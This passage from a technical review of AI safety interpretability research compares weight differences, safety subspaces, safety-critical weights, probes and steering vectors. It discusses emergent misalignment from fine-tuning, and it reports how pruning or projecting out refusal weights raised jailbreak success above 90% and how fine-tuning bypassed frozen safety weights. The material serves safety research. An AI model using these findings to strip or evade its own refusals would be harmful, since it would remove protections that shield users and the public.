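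With Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. These are the averages for the students:

| Training method | After training on varied everyday prompts | After training on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

An automatic filter had removed the teachers' visibly misaligned answers to the everyday prompts. Filtering the student's own answers during on-policy distillation made no difference in a test on another model, so the method was not simply reinforcing occasional bad answers.

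Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's effect from that of the data by training students on one model's answers with another model as teacher. When the teacher had learned to tutor medicine badly, students gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever of two misaligned models had written the training answers. When the teacher had learned to write bad sports summaries, the rates were 13% and 16%. The teacher also determined which kinds of request the misalignment spread to, while the choice of prompts mostly affected how much of it the student picked up.

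The study measured behaviour, not weights, but it shows that a dataset's name can be badly misleading. Anyone who read only the training problems would think a vector from the maths runs was a maths vector. The control for such a run needs the same prompts and an aligned teacher.

Askin's team also found that ordinary emergent misalignment spreads more readily to new topics than to new kinds of request. A model trained to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Controls for a harm vector should therefore match the kind of request as well as the topic.

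### Steps, optimiser, rank and seed

The length of τ depends largely on the learning rate and number of steps, but also on how closely the steps align. After 400 steps of length ℓ, τ has length 400ℓ if the steps all point the same way and only 20ℓ if they are mutually perpendicular. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports examples close to both extremes. The cosine between a new gradient and the running average of earlier ones was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. Setting α = 1 for both objectives can therefore mean comparing edits of very different sizes.

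The optimiser also changes the vector's direction. Suppose that 1% of the weights have gradient entries of size 1 and the rest have entries of size 0.001. A plain gradient descent step lies almost entirely within that 1%. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, so 99% of the step's squared length lies outside the 1%. The cosine between the two steps is only 0.11.

Later steps are less extreme, but the difference can persist. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 55.8% across six tests with plain gradient descent and 55.6% with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. AdamW changed 8.7% of the stored weights, compared with fewer than 0.02% for plain gradient descent. If AdamW's changes were all about the same size, the cosine between the two runs' vectors could be at most about 0.05, even though the objective, data and scores were nearly identical.

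LoRA's rank also limits the vector, because a rank-16 update can change each matrix's output along only 16 directions. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) measured four models fully fine-tuned with preference training or reinforcement learning, and found that the updates used over 99% of the available directions. If a full update were equally strong in all 4,096 directions of a matrix, a rank-16 update could have a cosine of at most 0.06 with it. However, Zhu and colleagues cite a report that rank 1 can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Changing the random seed also changes τ, so a difference between vectors trained with different objectives is weak evidence that the objective matters unless it exceeds the difference between seeds.

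### Crossing two concepts with two objectives

A factorial experiment separates the effect of the concept from that of the objective by training every combination of the two. Suppose a team chooses harmfulness and flattery as the concepts, and supervised fine-tuning and DPO as the objectives. The team writes a harmful, a flattering and a plain answer to each of a set of everyday questions. One supervised run trains on the harmful answers and the other on the flattering ones. The two DPO runs use these same answers as the preferred responses and the plain answers as the rejected ones. All four runs use the same starting model, optimiser, LoRA rank and seed.

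Suppose that each vector is the sum of a concept part and an objective part, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The expected cosines are:

| Vectors compared | If the concept part is twice as long | If the objective part is twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different objective | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Same objective, different concept | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Both different | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows the pattern to expect if the vector mainly tracks the concept. If the results match the last column, "supervised fine-tuning" would be a better name for the harm vector than "harm". If all three cosines are close to zero, each combination has its own direction. Seed noise will lower the measured cosines, so the cosine between repeats with new seeds is again the ceiling. The cosine in the bottom row may also be above zero, because all fine-tunes of a model can share some drift.

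Vectors from supervised fine-tuning may resemble each other whatever behaviour is being trained. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) proves that supervised gradients for different tasks have a positive cosine similarity if the gradients for all answers share one dominant direction. Reinforcement learning cancels that direction because the differences between each reward and the average reward sum to zero.

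Subtracting within each objective removes this shared part. The team subtracts the flattery vector from the harm vector for supervised fine-tuning, does the same for DPO, and compares the two differences. If the objective only adds a fixed part to each vector, the two differences will match except for noise. If they are nearly perpendicular while repeats of the same concept and objective agree well, the two objectives teach the same concepts by changing the weights in different ways.

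Different weight changes can still have the same effect, so the team should also add each vector to the starting model and measure harmful answers, flattery, refusals and answer length. The team should choose α so that each edit changes the model's outputs by the same KL divergence. If both harm vectors raise harmful answers without changing flattery, and both flattery vectors raise flattery without changing harmful answers, then "harm" would describe the effect of the harm vectors under either objective, even if the cosine between them is close to zero.

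## Whether safety has its own subspace in the weights

Even if no single vector represents safety, the weight changes that affect it might all lie within a small set of directions, a "safety subspace", that other kinds of learning don't affect. A developer could then fine-tune a model outside that subspace without weakening its refusals. Several published defences, including AsFT, are based on a similar assumption.

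### From a vector to a subspace

For one weight matrix, a weight difference Δ is itself a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum of simple parts:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, and the parts are ordered from largest σ to smallest.

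The first k output directions span a k-dimensional subspace. The projection onto it is P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are these directions. Damirchi and colleagues also used this projection. It splits any other update Δ′ to the same matrix into PΔ′, which writes only to the subspace, and (I − P)Δ′, which writes only to directions perpendicular to it. For example, suppose a later fine-tune writes with strength 2 to an alignment update's top direction and with strength 1 to a perpendicular direction. Projecting the fine-tune onto the top direction keeps 4/5 of its squared length.

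To compare two subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂, take perpendicular unit vectors that span each one as the columns of Q₁ and Q₂:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator sums the squared cosines between every vector in one set and every vector in the other. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies inside the larger. In d dimensions, a random k-dimensional subspace contains on average k/d of any vector's squared length, so the chance level is max(k₁, k₂)/d. Nadaf measured an overlap of 0.51 between four-dimensional persona subspaces in a 5,120-dimensional space, where the chance level is 0.0008. Chance overlap is much higher for larger subspaces. Two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 0.49 on average.

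### Looking for safety in the alignment update

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched for a safety subspace in two Llama and three Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their main candidate was the top directions of the alignment update (the aligned model's weights minus the pretrained model's). They also made a purer safety update by fine-tuning pretrained models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe.

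They fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems, and separately on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. They then kept only the part of each update that wrote to the candidate directions. If those directions were specific to safety, this should have preserved much of the harmful training and little of the maths training.

Neither update was concentrated in the candidate directions. The top quarter of them contained about as much of an update's squared length as a random quarter did, but affected behaviour more. In Llama 2 7B, the whole maths update raised accuracy on school maths problems from 20% to 30%, and the top quarter alone raised it to 24%. GPT-4o-mini rated harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The whole harmful update raised the average rating from 1.74 to 3.41, and the top quarter alone raised it to 2.34. The table shows the share of each rise that remained when only part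 of the update was kept, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Maths gain, random quarter | Maths gain, top quarter | Harm increase, random quarter | Harm increase, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17% | 35% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 21% | 43% | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 27% | 4% | 35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 30% | 40% | 10% | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% | 0% | 12% | 32% |

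Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, and that they are simply the directions in which a model is most sensitive to change. The top directions do amplify both in four of the five models, but it is doubtful that they do so equally. Averaged over the models, choosing the top quarter instead of a random quarter raised the surviving share from 13% to 37% for harm, but only from 20% to 29% for maths. The alignment directions may therefore amplify harmful learning modestly more than useful learning. The scores are too coarse to be sure, since a single percentage point of maths accuracy in Qwen 2.5 7B corresponds to 14% in the table.

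In a more practical test, the researchers trained models on a maths dataset in which 20% of the examples were harmful. They then removed the top alignment directions from the resulting update, hoping to reduce harm while preserving maths accuracy, but the two fell together. Removing the alignment directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it did not reduce harm any faster. General knowledge and refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same in the two Qwen models where they checked, so changes in these do not explain the result.

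The contaminated fine-tune of Llama 2 7B had 30% maths accuracy and a harm score of 3.08. With only half of the directions left in the update, these fell to 25% and 2.15, whether the researchers selected the directions using the alignment update or at random. The model kept half of the maths gain but less than a third of the added harm. Shrinking an update can evidently make this model safer even when the directions are chosen at random, which fits the suspicion that AsFT's penalty works partly by keeping updates small. But this isn't a dependable defence, because in Llama 3.2 1B a random half kept 38% of the maths gain and 49% of the added harm.

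The top directions of the alignment update might be the wrong place to look for a safety subspace, so Ponkshe's team also compared the dominant subspaces of the harmful, maths and alignment updates directly. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the harmful and alignment updates were never the closest pair, in any model or layer. One would expect them to share the most directions, because harmful training undoes what alignment did. (A subspace has no sign, so opposite updates overlap fully.) The harmful and maths updates were closest in the aligned models, and the maths and safety updates were closest in the models that the team had safety-tuned itself. The weight experiments gave the same overall result on a small Llama model that the team had safety-tuned with DPO.

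Finally, they ran 5,000 maths prompts, 5,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 5,000 from ToxiGen through each model, and compared the subspaces that held most of the activations' squared length for each set. Every pair of subspaces again overlapped more than expected by chance. The subspaces for the two harmful sets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the one for maths.

### What the largest directions can miss

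Maths problems and harmful chat differ in topic and format as well as harm, which should have made the two updates less alike, so these differences can't explain why the updates overlapped so much. The training recipe is a likelier explanation, because both fine-tunes started from the same weights and used the same optimiser and learning rate, whereas the model's developer produced the alignment update with other data and methods. A better-matched test would use contrastive subtraction on several topics and check whether the resulting weight differences share a subspace.

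The safety-tuned models avoid part of this problem because one team did all the fine-tuning. But their weight updates are a poor place to look for a safety subspace, because the tuning made the models only a little safer. It lowered the harm score of the pretrained Llama 2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54, while the developer's chat version scored 1.74.

A deeper difficulty is that SVD ranks directions by size. In the earlier example of a harmful chemistry vector, the format, topic and harm parts had lengths 4, 3 and 1. If each part were one of the singular directions, the top two would hold 96% of the squared length and none of the harm. Zhou and colleagues' defence, *LSSF*, keeps the leading directions of a safe model's outputs. They argue that the part of a safety vector that damages general ability can't be among those directions because it doesn't affect safety, but a direction can be large without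 affecting safety.

The same problem weakens the activation experiment. Suppose each activation has two coordinates. The first varies from prompt to prompt with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, for reasons unrelated to harm. The second is +1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one. In both groups, the first axis holds 100/101 of the squared length, or 99%. Comparing the directions that hold 95% of it therefore compares this axis with itself, and the overlap is 1. Yet the sign of the second coordinate correctly identifies every prompt as harmful or harmless. Including the second direction doesn't reveal the difference, because both subspaces are then the whole plane and the overlap is still 1.

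Harmful and harmless prompts can therefore share their dominant activation subspace and still be easy to separate with a linear boundary, as probes on real models often do. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering vectors can control refusal in a particular model. They say they are arguing against the stronger idea that a stable, low-dimensional subspace encodes only safety and can be edited without affecting other abilities. Their experiments are good evidence against treating the leading directions of an alignment update as such a subspace, but they don't support the paper's broader conclusion that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs".

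Evidence for a separate safety subspace can be equally inconclusive. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares safety updates with the main directions of the model's original weights. The similarity was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that LoRA builds a nearly orthogonal safety subspace. But both kinds of update taught safety, so the difference in similarity comes from using LoRA. LoRA updates for maths might be just as orthogonal to the original weights.

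### Choosing weights by their effect

Another approach ignores the size of an update and asks which individual weights a behaviour depends on. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight W in Llama 2's chat models by

|W · ∂L/∂W|

where L is minus the log-probability of a given answer. To first order, this is how much L would change if W were set to zero. They scored the weights once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions. They then took the weights that ranked high for refusals and removed any that also ranked high for ordinary answers, an operation called a set difference.

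Deleting the remaining weights, under 3% of the model, raised attack success from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. Deleting the top-ranked refusal weights without taking the set difference also made the model unsafe, but accuracy dropped to about 35%, so the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for other tasks.

Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with subspaces. Deleting the strongest of 4,096 output directions on the refusal data cut accuracy to 38%. They then deleted only the part of the six strongest refusal directions that was perpendicular to the 96 strongest directions for ordinary answers. Attack success rose to 71% on plain requests and to over 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy stayed at 58%. A linear subspace can therefore be fairly specific to refusal if researchers choose it by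 contrast with useful behaviour. This is the most direct evidence against the broad conclusion of Ponkshe's team, although it comes from an older family of models and concerns refusal rather than all of safety.

Freezing these weights did little to protect the model from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions raised attack success to 94%, and freezing 67% of the weights, starting with those most important for safety, lowered that only to 89%. Changes to the remaining weights were apparently enough to bypass the refusals. Nadaf describes something similar for misalignment. After the most targeted of three edits to the weights, about 97% of the misalignment direction re-formed inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

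### Weights that support harmful answers

The 2026 pruning study mentioned earlier, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looks for the weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer once its refusals are out of the way. It keeps the sign of the score:

score = W · ∂L/∂W

Here L is minus the log-probability of a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy of the model. Setting a weight to zero changes L by about minus its score. If the weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, the score is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so deleting the weight raises L by about 0.1. The score is therefore negative for weights that support harmful answers and positive for weights that suppress them, and taking its absolute value would mix the two.

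The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were important for ordinary instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B and two larger Qwen models, this removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1, giving little credit for compliance without useful detail. The effect depended on the attack:

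| Attack | Model | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play instruction | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Refusal weights deleted and the answer started for the model | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The controls are unusually good. Deleting random weights of the same sizes, in the same parts of the model, had essentially no effect. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harm less. When the researchers applied the method to factual recall, factual and harmful answers got worse together, so the method doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to.

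Deleting the weights selected using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, after the researchers had removed requests that belonged to both the training and the test category. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm had many weights in common, but almost none in common with the set for trivia questions. This supports the earlier suggestion that the mechanisms for producing different kinds of harm may overlap more than those for recognising them.

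However, neighbouring behaviour got worse. Llama refused 70% of requests for ordinary financial advice, up from 2%. This subject is close to some requests that models learn to refuse. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely refused, but it apologised in 73% of its answers. Llama could still identify harmful requests when the researchers started its answer for it, but it also called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%. The weights are much more specific than the top directions of an alignment update, but they do more than support harmful answers.

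The study's earlier result on emergent misalignment came from deleting a different set of weights. The researchers chose that set by fine-tuning a model on 5,000 examples of bad advice and scoring the weights on its answers to 1,000 more prompts. Deleting the weights for harmful answers instead reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, so calling both sets "the harm weights" would give one name to two mechanisms.

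Training and size both affect how separable harmful answers are. With accuracy on trivia questions falling by at most five percentage points, deletion removed 92% of the harm from the aligned Llama model when an attack started its answer for it, but only 47.5% from the pretrained version. Among Qwen models, the researchers found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, separation with a substantial loss of other abilities at 7 billion, and the clearest separation at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested nothing above 7 billion, so some of their negative results may not hold for larger models.

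### Do different datasets select the same weights?

If a set of weights represents safety, different examples of safety should lead to roughly the same set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods, including that of Wei's team, with ten datasets each. For each method, they divided the number of components it selected with all ten datasets by the number it selected with at least one. This ratio is 1 if the method selects the same components with every dataset.

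For the unsigned score that Wei's team used, the ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46, depending on the model and the cut-off. Removing weights that were also important for useful behaviour lowered it to between 0.15 and 0.26. For another method, the ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.16 on Llama 2. The researchers also could not reproduce the layers that a layer-based method was supposed to identify. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

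With ten datasets, the ratio can be low even when the regions are mostly the same. Suppose every region has 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten regions and 20 are unique to that region. The ratio is then 80 / (80 + 200), or 0.29. If some of the 20 remaining weights in each region were shared with other regions, the same ratio would mean that fewer weights were common to all ten. The measured values are also far above chance, because ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common.

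The choice of data still clearly matters. In one series of tests, nine of the datasets came from a single source. Adding the last of these lowered the ratio by only 3.3%, but adding the final dataset, which came from a different source, lowered it by 23.7%. Li and colleagues did not test the pruning study's signed score. That score transfers between kinds of harm, which is a good sign but does not show that it is stable across ten datasets.

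### Different objects

The negative results on subspaces and the positive results on individual weights mostly don't conflict. An edit can be concentrated in a few weights but spread across many directions, or the reverse, so each method can miss what the other would find. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Suppose an edit changes 168 of them, or 0.001%, by equal amounts, with no two in the same row or column. Its SVD has 168 equally strong directions, and the top ten hold only 6% of its squared length. Now suppose an edit changes every weight by the same amount, with signs arranged so that the edit has a single direction. That direction holds all of the edit's squared length, but any set of 168 weights holds only 0.001% of it.

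It also matters whether one selects by size of change or by effect. Ponkshe's team selected directions by how much alignment had changed them, and found directions that matter for learning in general. Wei's team and the pruning study selected by effect on one behaviour and excluded what was important for others, which gave more specific results for both subspaces and weights.

Theus and colleagues rotated a model's internal coordinates. A rotation like theirs would spread an edit to a few thousand weights across many more, but two subspaces rotated together would keep the same overlap. The claim that safety has "a distinct set of weights" therefore applies only to one model as its developer stored it.

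Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same model. A team could express the deletion of the harmful-answer weights as a weight difference and measure how much of it lies in the top quarter of the alignment update's directions. If about 25% of it does, that would mean the dominant directions contain no special information about those weights. A much higher share would suggest that those directions do reflect the effect of alignment training on safety, mixed with everything else the model learned from it.

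## Weight differences compared with activation probes and steering vectors

Activations change with every prompt, so researchers can compare them directly between harmful and harmless requests, which they can't do with a weight difference. Probes and steering vectors, the two main tools for this, usually need less data and computing than a weight difference but are just as easy to mislabel.

### What each one measures

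A probe tests whether a researcher can read a property from a model's activations. For example, a linear probe for harmfulness, with direction w and threshold b, labels an activation h as harmful when w · h > b. High accuracy doesn't show that the model uses this information. With a steering vector v, the researcher tests how changing the activations affects what the model writes, by replacing h with h + αv while it runs. A weight difference contains the changes training made to the weights, including those that don't affect behaviour.

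The table compares them for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose activations have 5,120 entries at each layer.

| | Probe | Steering vector | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can one read the property from the activations? | Does adding this direction change behaviour? | What did training change? |
| Size | About 5,000 numbers per layer | About 5,000 numbers per layer | About 14 billion numbers, or far fewer in LoRA form |
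| Dependence on the prompt | Gives each prompt its own score | Adds the same vector for every prompt | Shifts the activations differently for each prompt |
| What it takes to make one | Labelled examples | Usually pairs of contrasting prompts | Two sets of weights, so usually a training run |
| Cost while the model runs | One dot product | One addition per token and layer | None, once it is part of the weights |

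Extracting a direction from activations can require much less data than fine-tuning a model to obtain a weight difference. Nadaf extracted persona directions from 12 prompts in each of four domains, and Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko built a steering vector from 80 labelled pairs. The insecure-code dataset, which is used for fine-tuning, has 6,000 examples.

### From a change in weights to a change in activations

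A linear layer turns an input z into Wz. Steering adds a fixed vector to this output, whereas changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔWz, which depends on z. The simplest LoRA update has rank 1 and the form ΔW = urᵀ, so it shifts the output by (r · z)u. This shift always lies along u, but its size depends on the input's component along r.

Suppose r · z is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. The weight change then shifts the activations by 2u on harmful requests and doesn't change them on harmless ones. If half the prompts are harmful, the average shift is u. Using u as a steering vector would produce half the shift on harmful requests and an unwanted shift on harmless ones. If r · z were instead +1 for half the prompts and −1 for the rest, the average shift would be zero, even though the weight change affects every prompt.

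A steering vector v can be converted exactly into a weight change, because adding v to a layer's output for every token is the same as adding v to the layer's bias, the constant term in its formula. Steering vectors are therefore equivalent to a small, simple class of weight changes.

For a whole network, the link is a first-order expansion. If h(x; θ) is the activation at some layer for prompt x, then a small weight change δ gives

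h(x; θ + δ) − h(x; θ) ≈ D_θh(x; θ) δ

The matrix D_θh contains the derivative of each activation entry (rows) with respect to each weight (columns). The right-hand side is called the pushforward of δ. One can approximate it without building the matrix, which would have tens of trillions of entries in the Qwen model. To do this, one runs the model with weights θ and θ + εδ for a small ε, subtracts the first activation from the second, and divides by ε.

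In the earlier two-weight network, y = w₁ · w₂ · x, we can treat y as the activation. At w₁ = w₂ = 1, the pushforward of a weight difference δ = (δ₁, δ₂) is (δ₁ + δ₂)x. The two runs that doubled the output had weight differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0, but both have the pushforward x. Comparing pushforwards can therefore reveal a similarity that comparing the weight differences directly would miss.

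The approximation can fail in the same network. The pushforward of (1, −1) is zero, but adding that vector at full strength changes the output from x to 0. With weights (1 + α, 1 − α), the output is (1 − α²)x, so the effect is entirely second-order in α.

### Averaging over prompts

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko propose the pushforward's average over prompts as a steering vector. Let v(x) be the shift for prompt x, and g(x) the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. To first order, the shift changes the loss on that prompt by g(x) · v(x). Writing ḡ and v̄ for the averages over prompts,

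average of g · v = ḡ · v̄ + average of (g − ḡ) · (v − v̄)

Steering with v̄ gives only the first term on the right. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko describe the average as having the same first-order effect on the loss as the weight change, but that requires the second term to be zero. The second term is zero if every prompt gets the same shift. It is large if the weight change acts mainly on the prompts where it matters, as would be the case for a harm vector that switches off refusals only for dangerous requests. The steering vector also leaves out anything the weight change does in later layers.

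They tested the idea on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They took one gradient step on true-or-false statements made from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and averaged the resulting shift at each layer to get a gradient-step vector. They then subtracted the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones to get an activation-difference vector. The cosine similarity between the two vectors peaked at 0.58, around layers 19 and 20. Adding the gradient-step vector to the original model raised accuracy on held-out questions by up to 10 percentage points. As its strength varied, its effect closely followed that of the activation-difference vector.

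Activations in this model have 896 entries, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and a cosine of 0.58 is clearly not chance. But only about a third of either vector's squared length lies along the other (0.58² ≈ 0.34), and 0.58 was the best value across the layers and learning rates tested. The match appeared at a learning rate of 0.0001 and collapsed at 0.001, where the step was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

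They don't report a comparison with a gradient step on an unrelated task. Training on any short question with a one-word answer might shift late-layer activations in a similar direction, and part of the 0.58 would then come from the format. In a noisier version of the experiment, they built steering vectors from random weight changes that happened to help. The best gain on BoolQ for the same small model was 10.7 points, but a random activation direction of the same length gained 5.7. In OLMo-7B, the corresponding vector gained 1.2 points on BoolQ and lowered scores on other tasks by an average of 17 points.

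### First-order steering

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, apply the same expansion to complete LoRA updates. Suppose that n updates teach n behaviours, and that the edited model adds them with strengths s₁ to s_n, as in task arithmetic. The activation is then

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + J(x)s + remainder

Column k of J(x) is the pushforward of update k. Averaging J(x) over prompts gives the constant matrix A that best approximates J(x) in the least-squares sense. The columns of A are the steering vectors, and the product As is their sum weighted by the entries of s.

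The method makes two errors, and Kunda and colleagues bound each of them. The first comes from ignoring curvature:

‖remainder‖ ≤ ½‖s‖² Σᵢ max‖Hᵢ‖

Here Hᵢ holds the second derivatives of the activation's i-th entry with respect to the strengths, and the maximum is over the line from zero to s. If the largest Hᵢ stays the same, doubling the strengths quadruples the limit. The second error comes from using one matrix for all prompts:

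average of ‖J(x) − A‖² ≤ L²Q²/2

L is the greatest distance in activation space between any two inputs in the dataset, and Q is the maximum rate at which J changes with the input. A behaviour that depends strongly on the prompt can have a large Q, and then the bound allows a large error even for tiny edits. Both bounds apply to activations, so neither directly measures how much the model's answers will differ.

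They tested three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language. They trained a LoRA update for each, applied every combination of the three, and used classifiers to measure how often a requested style appeared. These are the averages over the three styles, using ordinary task arithmetic:

| Model | Updates added to the weights | First-order vectors, all layers | First-order vectors, one layer | Best other steering method, one layer |
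|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% | 25.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 31.3% |

Averaged over the three models, the one-layer vectors scored 42.6% and the best other method scored 30.3%. A version that also trains correction terms to reduce the curvature reached 46.4%. Most of the advantage comes from Qwen (see the table). On the other two models, the first-order vectors barely beat the best alternative.

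Even with vectors at every layer, steering reproduced less than half of the weight updates' effect in Mistral and Gemma. The loss was clearest for analogies. In Mistral, the weight updates produced them 77.5% of the time and the steering vectors 0.3%. In Qwen, though, the steering vectors produced them 69.8% of the time, so a fixed shift can produce analogies even though each has to fit the question. How much of a weight difference's effect steering vectors can reproduce evidently depends on the model as well as the behaviour.

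Kunda and colleagues measured how often the requested styles appeared but not whether other behaviour stayed the same, so their scores don't establish specificity. They also didn't test harmfulness. A useful next experiment would be to calculate the pushforward of a harm vector and compare it with the separate harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues found. Because fine-tuning a model to comply barely affected its internal judgement of harm, the pushforward should lie mostly along the refusal direction, in which case "harm vector" would be the wrong name.

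### When a probe's accuracy misleads

Comparing a weight difference with an activation direction is only useful if the direction represents the concept it is named after. A probe can score well even if its direction does not represent the concept, because the probe is flexible, because the labels track something simpler, or because the test prompts share the quirks of the training prompts.

Flexibility is a particular problem in high dimensions. A linear probe can separate almost any 20 examples in a 4,096-dimensional space, whatever their labels, so perfect accuracy on the training examples is not evidence that the probe has found a concept. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a stricter check, called a control task, for probes of grammatical properties such as parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe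 could learn the labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If both accuracies are 95%, the probe could have learned the real task by memorising words too.

A control task for harm could give each topic a random label so that, for example, poisons and chess count as "harmful" while weapons and cookery don't. If a probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, its accuracy could come from recognising topics. The 55 probes of Shah and colleagues would be good candidates for this test.

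Word choice is an even simpler shortcut. Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts in a dataset contain a word such as "bomb" or "hack", and 5% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only those words will be 92.5% accurate on a balanced test set from the same source, but it would get nearly everything wrong on harmless questions about bath bombs and harmful requests phrased in euphemisms. Prompts held out from the original dataset can't reveal this because they contain the same shortcut, so the test set needs harmless prompts that contain the words and harmful prompts that don't.

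The labels may also mark something other than harm. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and, for each, subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same 115 prompts. The resulting direction separated activations labelled "misaligned" from those labelled "aligned" with 99.6% accuracy, but the labels only record which model produced each activation. This result shows that the direction can distinguish a fine-tuned model from its original, which would also be possible after many harmless fine-tunes.

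Syed therefore repeated the training on secure code, a control that most work on these directions lacks. In the one model tested, the secure-code run gave chance accuracy (50.0%) and an effect size of zero. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the direction reflects the insecurity of the code.

The zero is surprising, however, because a difference between averages picks up any consistent shift, and benign runs can cause a large one, as in the experiments of Nghiem and colleagues. Perhaps secure code was so close to what the model already wrote that training changed very little. The test would also have given zero if the secure-code update had not been active, so it needs repeating with other models and seeds.

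Syed measured "code spillover", meaning code or references to insecure code in answers to questions that weren't about programming. Subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned Qwen model's activations cut such answers from 70 to 32 out of 115. Random and perpendicular directions of the same length had much less effect in three of the four models. Adding the direction to the original models barely raised spillover in Qwen, from 4 answers to 14, and had no effect in the others. The direction is useful for removing spillover, but "unsolicited code" may be a better name for it than "misalignment", because unwanted code in an answer about deception is not obviously a sign of bad intent, and a model trained on secure code might produce it too.

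### Do harmful fine-tunes share a direction?

Activation directions agree across independent runs much better than LoRA weight differences do. Nadaf compared the activation directions of models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found an average similarity of 0.90 over 24 layers, with layer values from 0.84 to 0.94. Random LoRA updates with matched properties gave a baseline of 0.11. They are a better control than random activation vectors, which would have given 0.014.

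Random updates are a weak control because they involve no learning. In two of the models Nghiem and colleagues studied, even training on maths moved activations in much the same direction as training on bad medical advice. However, they compared movement along seven trait directions, where high cosines are easier to get than in the full space. Comparing three benign fine-tunes, one each on medicine, finance and sport, would show how much of the 0.90 comes from learning to give advice.

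Nadaf did include a stronger control for the persona subspaces, by extracting subspaces from contrasts in writing style, such as formal and casual. The style subspaces had an overlap of 0.80 across medicine, finance, sport and code, compared with 0.51 for the persona subspaces. Agreement across domains is therefore weak evidence that a subspace represents the concept it is named after. Nadaf also found an overlap of 0.18 between the main persona subspace and the main style subspace, well above the chance level of 0.002. The persona subspace therefore has a stylistic component, but most of it is not shared with the style subspace.

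Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another way that models that share a harm direction can differ. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six harmful datasets. A linear classifier for harmful behaviour, trained on one model's activations, also worked well on the other models. So did a classifier for self-assessment, which is how misaligned the model says it is. Within each model, the two classifiers' directions were nearly perpendicular.

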